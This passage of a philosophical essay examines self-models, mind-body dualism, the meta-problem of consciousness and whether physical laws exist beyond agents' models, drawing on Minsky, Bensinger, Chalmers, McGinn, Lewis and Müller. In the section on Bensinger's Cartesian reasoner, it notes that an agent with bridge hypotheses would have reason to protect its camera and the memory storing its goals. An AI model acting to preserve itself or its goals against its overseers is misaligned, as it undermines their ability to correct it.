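For Minsky, one thing is a model of another if somebody can use the first to answer questions that interest them about the second. Emmy doesn't have to drop a cup to tell you what would happen if she did, so something inside her must stand in for the cup and the floor.

She can answer simple questions about herself in the same way. If you ask how tall she is, she looks it up in her self-model. But "What kind of thing are you?" is too broad to look up. Minsky thought that she would have to make general statements about the self-model as a whole, which would require a second model that describes the first.

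He next claims that a person's model of the world has two main parts. One covers shapes, weights and forces, and the other covers goals, meanings and social life. If you find a ladder leaning against your house, you can ask what is holding it up, or who put it there and why. You can also explain your own actions in both ways. Your arm went up because a muscle contracted and because you wanted to wave to a friend.

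Suppose Emmy models herself like this and has noticed that she does. If asked what she is, she will say that she has a mind as well as a body, because her self-model looks that way to her. If asked how the two are connected, she will give muddled answers, because the boundary between the parts is blurred and the links across it are too complicated for her to describe.

The first step is mostly a definition. The others are empirical claims: that people's models divide in roughly this way, that people notice the division in their models of themselves, and that they consult those models when they say what they are. Minsky reported no experiments on any of this. The philosopher David Chalmers mentions later research on "intuitive dualism" in children and adults in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018). He says in an early draft that most of it is about whether a self could move to another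 body or survive death. This research gives some support to the idea that people model persons separately from bodies, but not to Minsky's account of how they come to say so.

Minsky doubted that science would get rid of the division. Chemistry survived as a separate subject after quantum mechanics because the basic concepts of quantum theory are too remote from most practical problems in chemistry. Similarly, explaining a friend's bad mood in terms of single neurons would be no use in everyday life. Someone who believes that the mind is a physical process may therefore go on using a divided model.

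Minsky also suggested that the self-model acquires a third part, the will. Emmy can see rules behind some of her own behaviour but not the rest. She could put the rest down to chance, but Minsky thought that people dislike this as much as the idea that rules control them, so they credit a will instead. This third part never contains anything definite, because as soon as Emmy spots a regularity in what she does, she moves it to the part with the rules. The will is then little more than a name for behaviour that she can't predict and doesn't want to call random. Minsky conjectured that the idea of a will comes from a dislike of compulsion that begins in childhood.

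If Minsky is right, people would believe in a separate mind whether or not they had one. He concluded that the strength of this belief is evidence only about the believer's self-model. A dualist could accept all of this and still hold that the divided model happens to be correct.

### Bensinger's Cartesian reasoner

Minsky's agent could discover that its two descriptions refer to the same thing. Rob Bensinger, a writer on LessWrong, described an agent that couldn't discover this, because its designers built the separation into every hypothesis it can consider.

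The agent, Alice, sends a digit to her environment, a program called Everett, and gets a digit back. Suppose she considers four hypotheses: Everett always replies 0, always replies 1, repeats her digit, or reverses it. She first gives each a probability of 25%. If she sends a 1 and gets a 1 back, she can rule out that Everett always replies 0 or reverses her digit, and the other two hypotheses each go up to 50%.

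Alice could consider every possible program instead of four, as AIXI does, but each would still only generate the next digit she receives. Suppose she controls a robot and it falls into a volcano. The volcano melts the robot rather than sending it bad digits. Alice has no hypothesis in which this happens to her, so she will always expect another digit, however much she learns about how volcanoes look and behave.

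Bensinger calls such a reasoner Cartesian because René Descartes held that the mind could exist without the body. He is comparing Descartes's view to how Alice's hypotheses work, not to any opinion she has about minds.

His remedy is to give the agent "bridge hypotheses", which connect its physical states with its experiences. Emmy could then consider the hypothesis that what she sees depends on her camera, and that an anvil landing on her would end her experiences. If she wanted to paint as many tiles grey as possible, she would have a reason to protect the camera and the part of her memory that stores her goals. Her designers wouldn't have to list every danger in advance. But nobody knew how to state such hypotheses precisely, and Bensinger presented this as an open problem.

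One reader objected that an ordinary Cartesian agent can also represent its destruction, as a state of the world in which it can never again get what it wants. For example, Alice could believe that she will receive nothing but zeros after going near a volcano. This belief would keep her away from volcanoes, but she couldn't learn it by falling into one, since she would then receive nothing at all, not even zeros. It also doesn't cover damage that changes how she thinks, such as a pill that erases her memories, because her hypotheses are only about what she receives.

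People can easily imagine such a pill. Even those who believe in an immortal soul know that a blow to the head can change someone's personality, and they act on that knowledge by wearing helmets. So humans aren't much like Alice. If we tend to think of our minds as separate from our bodies, we can at least partly correct that tendency, which fits Minsky's account better.

### The attention schema

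The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed a more detailed theory of how a brain might come to describe itself wrongly. To control your arm, your brain uses a rough model of where the arm is and how it moves. This model leaves out individual muscle fibres. Graziano thinks the brain controls attention with a similar model, which he calls the attention schema.

Graziano summarises this theory as "awareness is a model of attention". Attention here is a process in which signals in the brain compete and the winners get more processing. The model, or schema, leaves out the neurons and the competition because the brain doesn't need these details to direct its attention. It represents you as having a hold on something, such as an apple. When you consult it, you say that you are aware of the apple.

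If awareness helps the brain to control attention, people should have less control over their attention to things they aren't aware of. In 2016 Taylor Webb, Hilary Kean and Graziano tested this by briefly showing people a cue on a screen, which a second shape sometimes prevented them from noticing. The researchers measured how much attention the cue attracted by its effect on a later task. The cue attracted attention whether or not people were aware of it, but when they weren't, their attention was less stable over time and depended more on how strongly the cue contrasted with its background.

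Graziano's theory predicts this, but the evidence isn't very specific to it, because many other theories imply that the brain can make better use of information that has reached consciousness. The experiment is also about the control of attention, not about why people find awareness mysterious.

Graziano sometimes says that the attention schema describes awareness as "ethereal", but Chalmers complains that he says surprisingly little about why it should. Chalmers also doubts that awareness is a model of attention. We seem to be aware of things at the edge of our vision that we aren't attending to, so awareness might be a simplified model of perception in general.

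A more serious problem is that we also have models of our own beliefs, and beliefs don't seem especially mysterious. You can know that you believe Canberra is in Australia without knowing anything about the neurons involved. Most people don't know how their computers work either, but they don't conclude that computers are nonphysical. So the fact that a self-model leaves out the machinery isn't enough to explain why the mind seems nonphysical. The objection also applies to Minsky, because beliefs belong to the psychological half of his divided model. He can explain why people think they have minds, but not why a pain seems so much stranger than a belief.

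Chalmers thinks colour offers a clue. The visual system has little information about how surfaces reflect light, so it represents objects as having simple qualities such as redness. This is a kind of lossy compression that works well for telling ripe fruit from unripe. The brain might then represent its own complicated interactions with the fruit as a simple relation, awareness of redness. Beliefs don't involve such qualities, which might be why they seem less mysterious. But most people can accept that objects don't really have these simple colours, and find it much harder to accept that they themselves don't have pains. Chalmers admits his proposal doesn't yet explain this difference.

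### The beautiful loop

Some researchers give self-models a larger role, as part of what makes an agent conscious. In the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, the cognitive scientist Ruben Laukkonen explains one such theory, the "beautiful loop", which he published in 2025 with Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria.

Laukkonen and his colleagues build on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and processes mainly the errors in its predictions. They propose three conditions for consciousness. First, the brain must have a unified model of reality that includes the body and the self. Second, interpretations of what is going on must compete to enter this model, and only those that seem reliable and fit the rest of it get in. Third, the brain must feed the model back into the process that produces it, so that the model contains information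 about itself.

The third condition is the loop, which Laukkonen describes as an extra layer that tracks how much confidence the brain places in each level of its predictions. This layer does not require an endless series of models within models. Minsky had pointed out in 1965 that a machine that tried to analyse each of its steps as it went would never get past the first.

Laukkonen says the competition between interpretations is easy to test, but the loop is harder to test. His main evidence for the loop comes from people losing consciousness. Some meditators can do this deliberately, and when they do, activity in different parts of their brains becomes less correlated. He reports the same finding for general anaesthesia, including with propofol and ketamine. A loop that runs through much of the brain would need widespread communication, so it should fail when that communication breaks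 down.

But many other processes would fail too. Laukkonen says his theory has much in common with global workspace theory and integrated information theory, two older theories that also connect consciousness with the sharing or integration of information. To find evidence that favours the loop over its rivals, researchers would have to interrupt it without disturbing the rest of the communication. Laukkonen hopes that magnetic or electrical brain stimulation may make this possible once researchers know more about how the brain produces such loops.

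Laukkonen says he and his colleagues developed the theory partly from their own experience of meditation. After about four weeks of intense work, they decided that much of what they had was wrong, and they built the paper from the parts that still seemed useful. He also says he has shown in half a dozen experiments that researchers can produce false feelings of insight, so experienced meditators' feeling that the loop is right is weak evidence for it.

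Even if every conscious brain had such a loop, we could still ask why having one feels like anything. A thermostat with a second thermostat monitoring it has some information about itself, but few people think it has experiences.

### The meta-problem

That question is a version of what Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all. He contrasts it with "easy" problems, such as how the brain learns or remembers, which researchers can solve by finding the mechanism responsible. The meta-problem is to explain why we think there is a hard problem.

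Chalmers counts the meta-problem as an easy problem. Saying that consciousness is mysterious is a behaviour, and he expects scientists to find a mechanism for this behaviour that they can describe without mentioning consciousness. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have written a simple program whose reports about itself resemble ours in some ways, although most people would deny that it is conscious.

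The mechanism would also have to allow for differences between people. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that ordinary people are much more willing to say that a robot can see red than that it can feel pain. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 56% thought the mind is physical and 27% thought it isn't. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine adds that people may share an intuition but differ in how seriously they take it. By Chalmers's own count in Closer To Truth, about a quarter of the published responses to him discuss whether such intuitions are universal or specific to particular cultures.

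If somebody found the complete mechanism, we could explain why people believe in consciousness without assuming that it exists, much as some atheists explain belief in gods. This would seem to leave us with no reason to think the belief is true.

Chalmers replies that an explanation can leave out something that helps cause what it explains. A neuroscientist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing only your brain. You would still be justified in believing in the table, as long as it helped to cause the belief. An engineer can describe a computer's calculation without mentioning the transistors that carry it out. Chalmers thinks consciousness may likewise carry out the processes that lead us to talk about it.

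He concedes that this makes it seem lucky that we are right about consciousness. If the same processes could have run without it, we could have said exactly the same things and been wrong. He would like to find a reason why the processes must involve consciousness, but doesn't claim to have one.

Illusionists think that the mechanism is all there is to find. Weak illusionists say that consciousness exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have, such as being nonphysical. Strong illusionists say that experience in Chalmers's sense does not exist, and that brains only represent themselves as having it. Chalmers argues that only the strong version would remove the hard problem, because if pain is real and entirely physical, we can still ask why those physical processes hurt.

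Chalmers argues against strong illusionism that people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism is true, nobody does, so it is false. An illusionist can answer that the theory predicts you will find it obvious that you feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not how obvious it seems to him, and the illusionist denies that this evidence exists.

In *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2019) asks what could justify our continuing to believe in consciousness once we have explained away all our intuitions about it. He calls this the hard meta-problem and thinks a realist would need some heavy-duty metaphysics to answer it.

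This is a fair challenge to Chalmers, because the mechanism would lead him to say the same things about his pain anyway, including that it is evidence. But it is just as fair to ask illusionists how a life without any experience could seem like this one. Chalmers thinks neither side has a satisfactory answer yet. Nobody has found the mechanism, so both sides are still arguing about what would follow if somebody did.

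### McGinn's cognitive closure

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that the link between the brain and consciousness is natural but that humans can't understand it. He called a mind cognitively closed to something if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A dog, for example, is cognitively closed to prime numbers. Prime numbers aren't supernatural, and better eyesight wouldn't help the dog understand them.

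McGinn assumed that some property of the brain explains consciousness, but he thought we had no way to discover it. When we look inward, we learn about our experiences but nothing about the brain. When we look at brains, we see cells, chemicals and electric currents, all arranged in space, but never an experience. McGinn thought we couldn't infer the property either, because the theories we invent to explain physical observations only introduce more physical things of the same general kind. He concluded that none of these methods would lead us to the link between brain and consciousness, although a different sort of mind might find it quite simple.

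This is the closest that philosophers have come to magic in Shminux's sense. An anaesthetist can reliably make a patient unconscious and bring them round, and anyone can cause pain with a pin, but we can't explain why events in the brain should feel like anything. If McGinn is right, an explanation exists, so consciousness is more like Emmy's book of spells with a secret key than the book with no rule. But Emmy understands what a key is and lacks only the time to search for it, whereas on McGinn's view we lack the concepts to understand the explanation, and faster computers wouldn't supply them.

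The claim about inference is the weakest part of the argument. Physicists have arrived at ideas, such as curved spacetime, that are very unlike anything they can see. Scientists can also combine the two sources of information by asking people what they are experiencing while measuring their brains. McGinn could reply that this only produces a longer table of which brain states go with which experiences, but such a table might lead to a theory, as the periodic table did.

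Daniel Dennett, a philosopher sympathetic to illusionism, objected that the comparison with animals is misleading because a dog can't understand questions about prime numbers, whereas we seem to understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. This makes our position look more hopeful than the dog's, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we can answer it, as with Emmy, who knows exactly what she is asking when she asks for the key.

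An illusionist would say that McGinn is looking for a link to something that doesn't exist. For those who think experience is real, his view is hard to test. A good explanation of consciousness would refute it, but centuries of failing to find one wouldn't prove it, just as Emmy's failure to find a rule in her digits doesn't prove that there isn't one.

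## Does what cannot be modelled call for dualism?

McGinn thinks that humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness, yet he isn't a dualist. Any answer to whether an agent can explain something is compatible with any answer to how many basic kinds of thing exist. So something could resist every attempt at a physical explanation and still be physical, though many people would conclude that it can't be.

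### Four worlds

| | Emmy can explain what happens | Emmy can't explain what happens |
|---|---|---|
| One basic kind of thing | Cells that follow Rule 90 | Cells that follow Rule 90, except that a few change colour at random |
| Mind and matter | Bodies and souls that follow a simple law | Bodies and souls, with moods that change at random |

The hardest of these to imagine is probably a world of souls that Emmy fully understands. Suppose every creature has a body and a soul. A soul has no parts, weight or location, and its only feature is how contented it feels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each night its contentment halves, then rises by 0.5 if the body ate that day. In the morning, the body goes out and finds food if the soul's contentment is below 0.6, and rests otherwise.

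A creature that wakes up with a contentment of 1 rests and wakes up the next day at 0.5. It then eats and wakes up at 0.75, rests and wakes up at 0.375, eats and wakes up at 0.6875. Its contentment gets closer and closer to alternating between one third and two thirds, so it eats every second day for the rest of its life. Emmy can work this out in advance, even though the law connects two basic kinds of thing.

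An inexplicable event neither implies dualism nor rules it out, but it could still be evidence for it. Suppose Emmy starts with a probability of 10% for dualism, and thinks that 60% of dualist worlds would contain something inexplicable, compared with 50% of other worlds. If she then finds something inexplicable, her probability for dualism rises to 11.8%. She would need a much bigger difference between the two percentages to become a dualist this way. Such a difference seems hard to justify, because even in a world with only one kind of thing, she may be unable to model coin flips and secret keys.

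### Evidence for dualism

Emmy might wonder why contentment counts as mental. In the nineteenth century, physicists tried to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically, through an invisible substance called the ether. They later accepted electric charge and electromagnetic fields as basic. Nobody called this dualism, because charge isn't mental. If Emmy renamed contentment "charge", all her predictions would stay the same, so she can't learn from the law alone whether souls feel anything.

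If souls affect bodies, though, some physical events have no sufficient physical cause. In Emmy's world, two identical bodies in identical surroundings can behave differently because one soul is at 0.5 and the other at 0.75. Similar evidence in humans would be a brain cell that fires when its inputs and chemistry aren't enough to make it fire. Physiologists know of none, although they have studied only a tiny share of the brain's tens of billions of cells.

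Finding neural firings with no sufficient physical cause wouldn't be enough to support dualism, either. Radioactive decay may also lack such a cause, and that isn't a reason to think atoms have minds. The firings would also have to match what the person was thinking or trying to do, and match it more closely than they matched anything physical. This would be hard to show, because a change in what someone is thinking normally comes with changes all over the brain.

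Another kind of evidence for dualism would be knowledge that could not have reached the brain physically. Some patients whose hearts have stopped say afterwards that they floated above their beds. Researchers have tested this by putting pictures on high shelves in hospital rooms, where only someone near the ceiling could see them. No patient in the published studies has identified one. If several did, and researchers could rule out that hospital staff had told them about the pictures, dualism would become more plausible.

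Some dualists don't expect to find unexplained firings in the brain. The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz thought that mind and body never affect each other, and that God set them going in step, like two clocks that always show the same time. The lack of unexplained firings counts against souls that move brain cells, but not against Leibniz's. Nothing people say or do could be evidence for his souls either, since their bodies would say and do the same things without them.

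### One thing, two aspects

In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner published a law connecting the strength of a sensation, S, with the intensity of the stimulus that causes it, I:

S = k log(I / I₀).

I₀ is the weakest stimulus that a person can notice, and k is a constant. If a lamp becomes ten times as bright, the sensation grows by the same amount whether the lamp was dim or bright at first. The law is only approximate, and later researchers preferred other formulas for many senses.

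Fechner believed that mind and matter are one thing seen from two sides, although a dualist could treat his law as a link between soul and body. He compared mind and matter to the two sides of a circle, which looks concave from inside and convex from outside, so nobody can see both from the same place. Philosophers call this view dual-aspect monism. Baruch Spinoza had defended a version of it in the seventeenth century. In the twentieth, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the psychologist Carl Jung suggested that mind and matter are aspects of a deeper reality that we can't observe directly.

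If dual-aspect monism is true, an agent may need two descriptions of its world and be unable to translate either into the other, even though the world contains only one basic kind of thing. Emmy couldn't distinguish such a world from Leibniz's by watching it, because mind and body are coordinated in both. Dual-aspect monism explains this more simply, since there aren't two things to coordinate, but its supporters can say very little about what the one thing is.

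### Defining the supernatural

In *Excluding the Supernatural*, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky adopted the historian Richard Carrier's definition of a supernatural explanation as one that appeals to "ontologically basic mental things", meaning minds or parts of minds that don't reduce to anything non-mental.

By this definition, Emmy's world of contented souls is supernatural, although she understands it completely. A ghost made of thin gas would be natural if its thoughts were just patterns in the gas, even if nobody worked out how it thought. Dual-aspect monism is harder to classify. If the deeper reality is neither mental nor physical, then minds come from something non-mental, but not in the way Carrier presumably meant.

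Shminux's miracles don't have to be supernatural in this sense, since there is nothing mental about a second moon that appears for an hour. An unseen god could have put it there, but Emmy's failure to find a cause is no more evidence for a god than for any other cause she can't observe.

Magic is a little different because spells respond to words. If only the sound matters, a spell is like a key that fits a lock. But if a spell works in any language, including one that Emmy made up that morning, whatever produces the effect must respond to what she means, and we would naturally suspect a mind.

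Even so, that mind might be made of ordinary parts. In Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a character can't believe that a magic pouch understands speech, because programmers with the fastest supercomputers had failed to do this in 35 years. Shminux (now Shmi on LessWrong) quoted the line as outdated. Ordinary software can now respond to spoken requests without containing any basic mental things.

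TAG, another LessWrong commenter, objects that Carrier's definition covers what exists but not how people claim to know about it. Someone might be certain, purely on faith, that there is a planet beyond Neptune. Carrier's definition doesn't count this belief as supernatural, even if the person thinks God put it in their mind. It seems reasonable to want a second word for such claims, since a belief can rest on faith without being about anything supernatural, and vice versa.

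TAG has a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's use of the definition. Yudkowsky argued that we can rule out the supernatural without looking for evidence. He reasoned that if the usual view of physics is right, our brains are made of quarks, so they can only imagine and predict what something made of quarks can. Nobody could then derive a testable prediction about a world with irreducible minds. TAG replies that we learned what brains are made of by investigating them, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on evidence.

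The world of contented souls also seems to be a counterexample, because a brain made of quarks can easily work out that its creatures eat every second day. Yudkowsky could answer that a number between 0 and 1 isn't really a feeling. That is fair, but it only shows that we can't tell from a prediction whether a basic quantity is mental, so some basic quantities may still be mental.

TAG thinks the real evidence that everything reduces to physics is how often scientists have succeeded in such reductions, as they did with much of chemistry and biology. When they fail, it may be because they aren't clever enough, they need more time, or the world has more than one basic level. Emmy faces the same uncertainty about the digits she hasn't explained.

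### Do laws exist only in agents?

Even someone who doesn't believe in souls might think that the laws governing matter exist in addition to matter itself. Shminux's post denied this, and in the discussion below it Shminux claimed that causes and explanations also exist only in the minds of agents.

One reader asked why the planets went round the Sun before there were any people to think about it. The reader argued that if laws exist only in minds, they can't make anything happen outside them, so it must be a huge coincidence that the planets keep to their orbits. Shminux answered that the reason is Newton's law, which is an abstraction from the models inside agents, and that "coincidence" is the wrong way to look at it because the world is simply what it is.

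This doesn't answer the question. An explanation can be something a person says or thinks, or it can be the facts that make it true. When a doctor explains a fever by an infection, the doctor's thought may be a minute old, but the infection began days ago. Shminux is right that the thought exists only in a mind, but the reader was asking about something more like the infection. A thought that people first had in the seventeenth century can't be why planets moved as they did four billion years earlier.

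Another reader complained that Shminux had made a claim without arguing for it. Laws certainly exist in textbooks and in people's heads, the reader said, but they may also exist in the world, just as a map of Paris doesn't show that there is no Paris. Shminux replied that we are tiny embedded agents with no direct access to reality, so we have to make do with models. The reader pointed out that lacking direct access to reality doesn't mean that we have no access to it or that it doesn't exist.

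Shmi is more comfortable with the view that it is "models all the way down", but is willing to accept provisionally that something like a universe exists. The reader called this incoherent and asked what the models were models of. This is a good question because Emmy's forecasts are often wrong, and if nothing existed outside her models, it would be hard to say what made the forecasts wrong.

A third reader defended Shminux by asking what anyone would observe differently if "Platonic" things existed. The critic replied that everything would look very different if gravity followed an inverse-cube law. This is true, since the slightest disturbance would then send a planet in a circular orbit spiralling into the Sun or away from it. But the inverse-square and inverse-cube laws describe two different regularities, and someone who doesn't believe in laws outside the mind can record either one.

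The critic's better reply was that scientists don't judge theories only by their predictions. Yudkowsky, for instance, prefers the many-worlds interpretation to its rivals because he finds it simpler, even though it makes the same predictions. So observations alone may not settle whether laws exist outside minds, but there could still be good reasons to believe that they do.

Shminux's earlier position, in *Physics has laws, the Universe might not*, was easier to defend. Shminux granted that our physical laws might well be objective laws of the universe, and said only that a minimal account doesn't need to assume so. An agent's limits give it a good reason to leave open whether the universe has objective laws, but they don't show that it has none.

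### Why is the world compressible?

Shminux thinks it would make more sense to ask why agents can compress their world at all. The only answer Shminux knows is the anthropic one, that if nobody could compress the world, there would be no agents to wonder about it.

Mitchell_Porter, in *All of Mitchell_Porter's Comments + Replies*, asked how minds could extract information from an environment that didn't already have some structure. Gordon Seidoh Worley, another LessWrong writer, answered that an uneven distribution of energy would be enough, and that calling this "structure" was a stretch. But a record of coin flips is uneven too, and Emmy could live beside it forever without learning to predict the next flip. Agents need unevenness they can compress, and it has to exist before they do. Worley may still be right that how we divide the world into concepts depends on how our minds work.

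The anthropic answer explains some order, but probably not as much as we see. If observers lived in an orderly stretch of an endless random sequence, as Calude and Svozil imagined, the pattern would on average hold for only one more digit than they needed to exist.

*A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* applies this to physics. If a universe lasts forever in a state of disorder, its particles will occasionally form an observer by chance. Most of these observers will be single brains, which dissolve almost immediately. Larger ordered systems form by chance exponentially less often.

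When a reader raised this problem, Shminux cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that nobody can coherently believe they are a Boltzmann brain. Your reasons for believing the physics would be your memories of books and experiments. If you were a chance collection of particles, those memories would be false, so you would have no reason to believe the physics.

Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, adds that the Boltzmann brain idea lacks the physical basis of Boltzmann's nineteenth-century arguments. He also says a random fluctuation would be much more likely to produce a "batty brain", with jumbled memories, than a coherent one. We should expect this, because a set of memories can be jumbled in far more ways than it can fit together.

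These are good reasons to think we aren't Boltzmann brains, but they don't help Shminux, because if we aren't chance fluctuations, we still need some other explanation for the order.

Pales (2021), in *Why are laws of physics stable?*, raises another problem for the anthropic answer. Our existence may explain why the laws have been stable until now, but it doesn't seem to explain why we should expect them to stay that way.

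### Laws as summaries

The philosopher David Lewis developed an account of laws that would suit Shminux in many ways. *Natural Laws Are Descriptions, not Rules*, a LessWrong post, explains it. The account starts with all the truths about the world that some language can express. You can choose a few of these truths as axioms and deduce others from them. If you choose every truth as an axiom, the system will include everything but won't be simple. If your only axiom is "Stuff happens", the system will be simple but almost uninformative. On Lewis's account, the laws of nature are the axioms of the system that best balances simplicity and information.

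This closely resembles the two-part description of Emmy's coin, where the bias was worth recording because it took 5 bits and saved more than 100 elsewhere. Lewis adds that the probabilities in laws involving chance should fit what actually happens.

Lewis's account has a loophole. Suppose we invent a word, "F", that applies to all the events in the actual world and to no others. "Everything is F" is a very short axiom that rules out every other possible world. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, because it can differ between programming languages by up to a fixed amount, which may be enormous. Someone could design a language in which the one-digit program "1" prints Emmy's entire book of spells, even if the book follows no rule.

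Lewis closed the loophole by allowing only the vocabulary of fundamental physics. The preferred approach in the LessWrong post is to let each vocabulary have its own laws, so the laws of economics are the best system stated in terms of prices and demand. This fits well with coarse-graining, where a coarse description of traffic can have its own rule. But it doesn't solve the problem of "F" unless we can also say which vocabularies are reasonable.

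Even with a fixed vocabulary, the standard of simplicity seems to come from us. If Martians found different things simple, they might arrive at different laws. Lewis recognised the problem and hoped that one system would be best by any reasonable standard. This is plausible in a Rule 30 world, where an 8-bit rule and one black cell replace an endless list of colours. But if two systems were almost equally good, the choice of standard would determine which one contained the laws. We could define "law" as whatever is best by our present standard, but Martians could do the same with theirs, and neither of us would be making a mistake.

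That should worry Shminux less than it worried Lewis, because Shminux already thinks that laws depend on agents. On the post's account, the regularities are in the world, and only their status as laws depends on us. The planets were therefore moving regularly before anyone called it a law, which is a better answer to the question about them than the one Shminux gave.

However, it isn't obvious that a summary can explain anything. If the average mark in a class is 70%, that can't be why one pupil got 70%, because the average depends on each pupil's mark. Similarly, if Newton's law is only a summary of how things move, the motion of Mars is part of what makes it true, so the law seems unable to explain that motion. Barry Loewer, a philosopher who defends a version of Lewis's view, replies that "explain" has two meanings. The motions explain the law by making it true, while the law explains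 each motion by showing how it fits a pattern that covers many others. This is a reasonable description of what physicists do, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know why there is a pattern.

### Laws that govern

Nomic realists believe that laws exist independently of any mind or model. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, suggests that laws are fundamental facts that govern the world by limiting what is physically possible. For example, a switch that is either on or off each day has eight conceivable histories over three days. If it is a law that the switch changes every day, only two are physically possible, on-off-on and off-on-off.

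*Natural Laws Are Descriptions, not Rules* calls governing laws "utterly mysterious" and asks how something abstract could force electrons to repel one another. Chen can answer that a law only limits which histories can happen, so it needn't push anything. But the post also asks how anyone could tell whether electrons have to repel one another or simply always do. A nomic realist who is repeatedly asked why they repel will eventually say "because it is the law", which the post treats as no different from saying that's just how things are.

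One of Shminux's critics thinks that nomic realism does make a difference, because it explains, without mentioning observers, why the world is compressible. This is only partly right, because laws can be complicated. A law could be as long as Emmy's table of 65,536 unrelated effects, or could require electrons to repel one another until next Tuesday and attract one another afterwards. Such a world would be lawful, but an agent might find it very hard to compress or predict. To explain the order we see, nomic realists must add that the laws are simple, and Chen does count simplicity as a hallmark of laws. But the critic's answer doesn't explain why the laws are simple.

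Another of Shminux's readers suggested a view between these two. Modern physics describes several dozen fields, and the laws of nature are just what those fields are like. On this view, nothing has to force electrons to repel one another, because something that didn't repel electrons wouldn't be an electron. Shmi doubted that physicists agree that the fields "actually exist". Even if the fields do exist, we could still ask why the world contains fields that are so easy to describe.

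### Starting with the observer

Shminux starts with a world and finds the laws inside its agents. The physicist Markus Müller, in *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), starts instead with an agent and asks what it should expect to observe next. The world outside the agent comes in only later, as an approximate description of what the agent observes.

Müller introduces the question with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has paid a company to scan him after his death and simulate him on a computer. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says there is nothing to ask, because the only facts are that there is a human being now and will be a computer running a simulation later. Müller thinks the patient's question has an answer, even though a complete list of such facts wouldn't contain it.

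Müller proposes assuming that universal induction works in every situation, including this one. Universal induction, which AIXI uses to predict its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose an agent has seen "01" a thousand times. A program that prints "01" forever is very short, but one that stops after exactly a thousand repetitions also has to contain the number 1,000. This takes about ten more bits, so the longer program gets far less weight. The agent should therefore expect the pattern to continue.

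AIXI uses this to make guesses about a world that already exists. Müller treats it as the basic law of what agents will observe. His theory then predicts that they will usually seem to live in an external world with simple laws that involve chance. It also implies that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many of them there are. The theory avoids the difficulty Pales raised, because the programs that best explain the order so far mostly go on producing it.

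The patient's answer would be a probability that depends on how information is arranged in him and in the simulation. Müller also claims that switching off a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people in it.

Algorithmic idealism isn't dualism, because it doesn't start with mind and matter as two separate things. Despite its name, it isn't a theory about consciousness, and Müller says it isn't really a form of idealism (roughly, the view that reality is mental). If it is right, an agent that finds simple laws everywhere has learned only that its observations follow the rule Müller proposes, not that laws govern matter.

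But Müller explains why the world is compressible only by assuming something similar. The theory gives more weight to short programs, so the order in our observations comes from a built-in preference for simplicity. This preference and Chen's simple laws seem equally mysterious.

The predictions about simulations are also very hard to test. The simulated patient would say that he had woken up whether or not the original patient experienced anything after he died. Müller accepts that other people can't check such predictions, but thinks we should trust them if the same theory gets ordinary physics right. A rival theory could make the same predictions as his for every ordinary experiment and still predict that the patient never wakes up. Müller could reply that his theory is the simpler way to extend the methods of science to such cases, but this would persuade only someone who already expected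 the truth to be simple.
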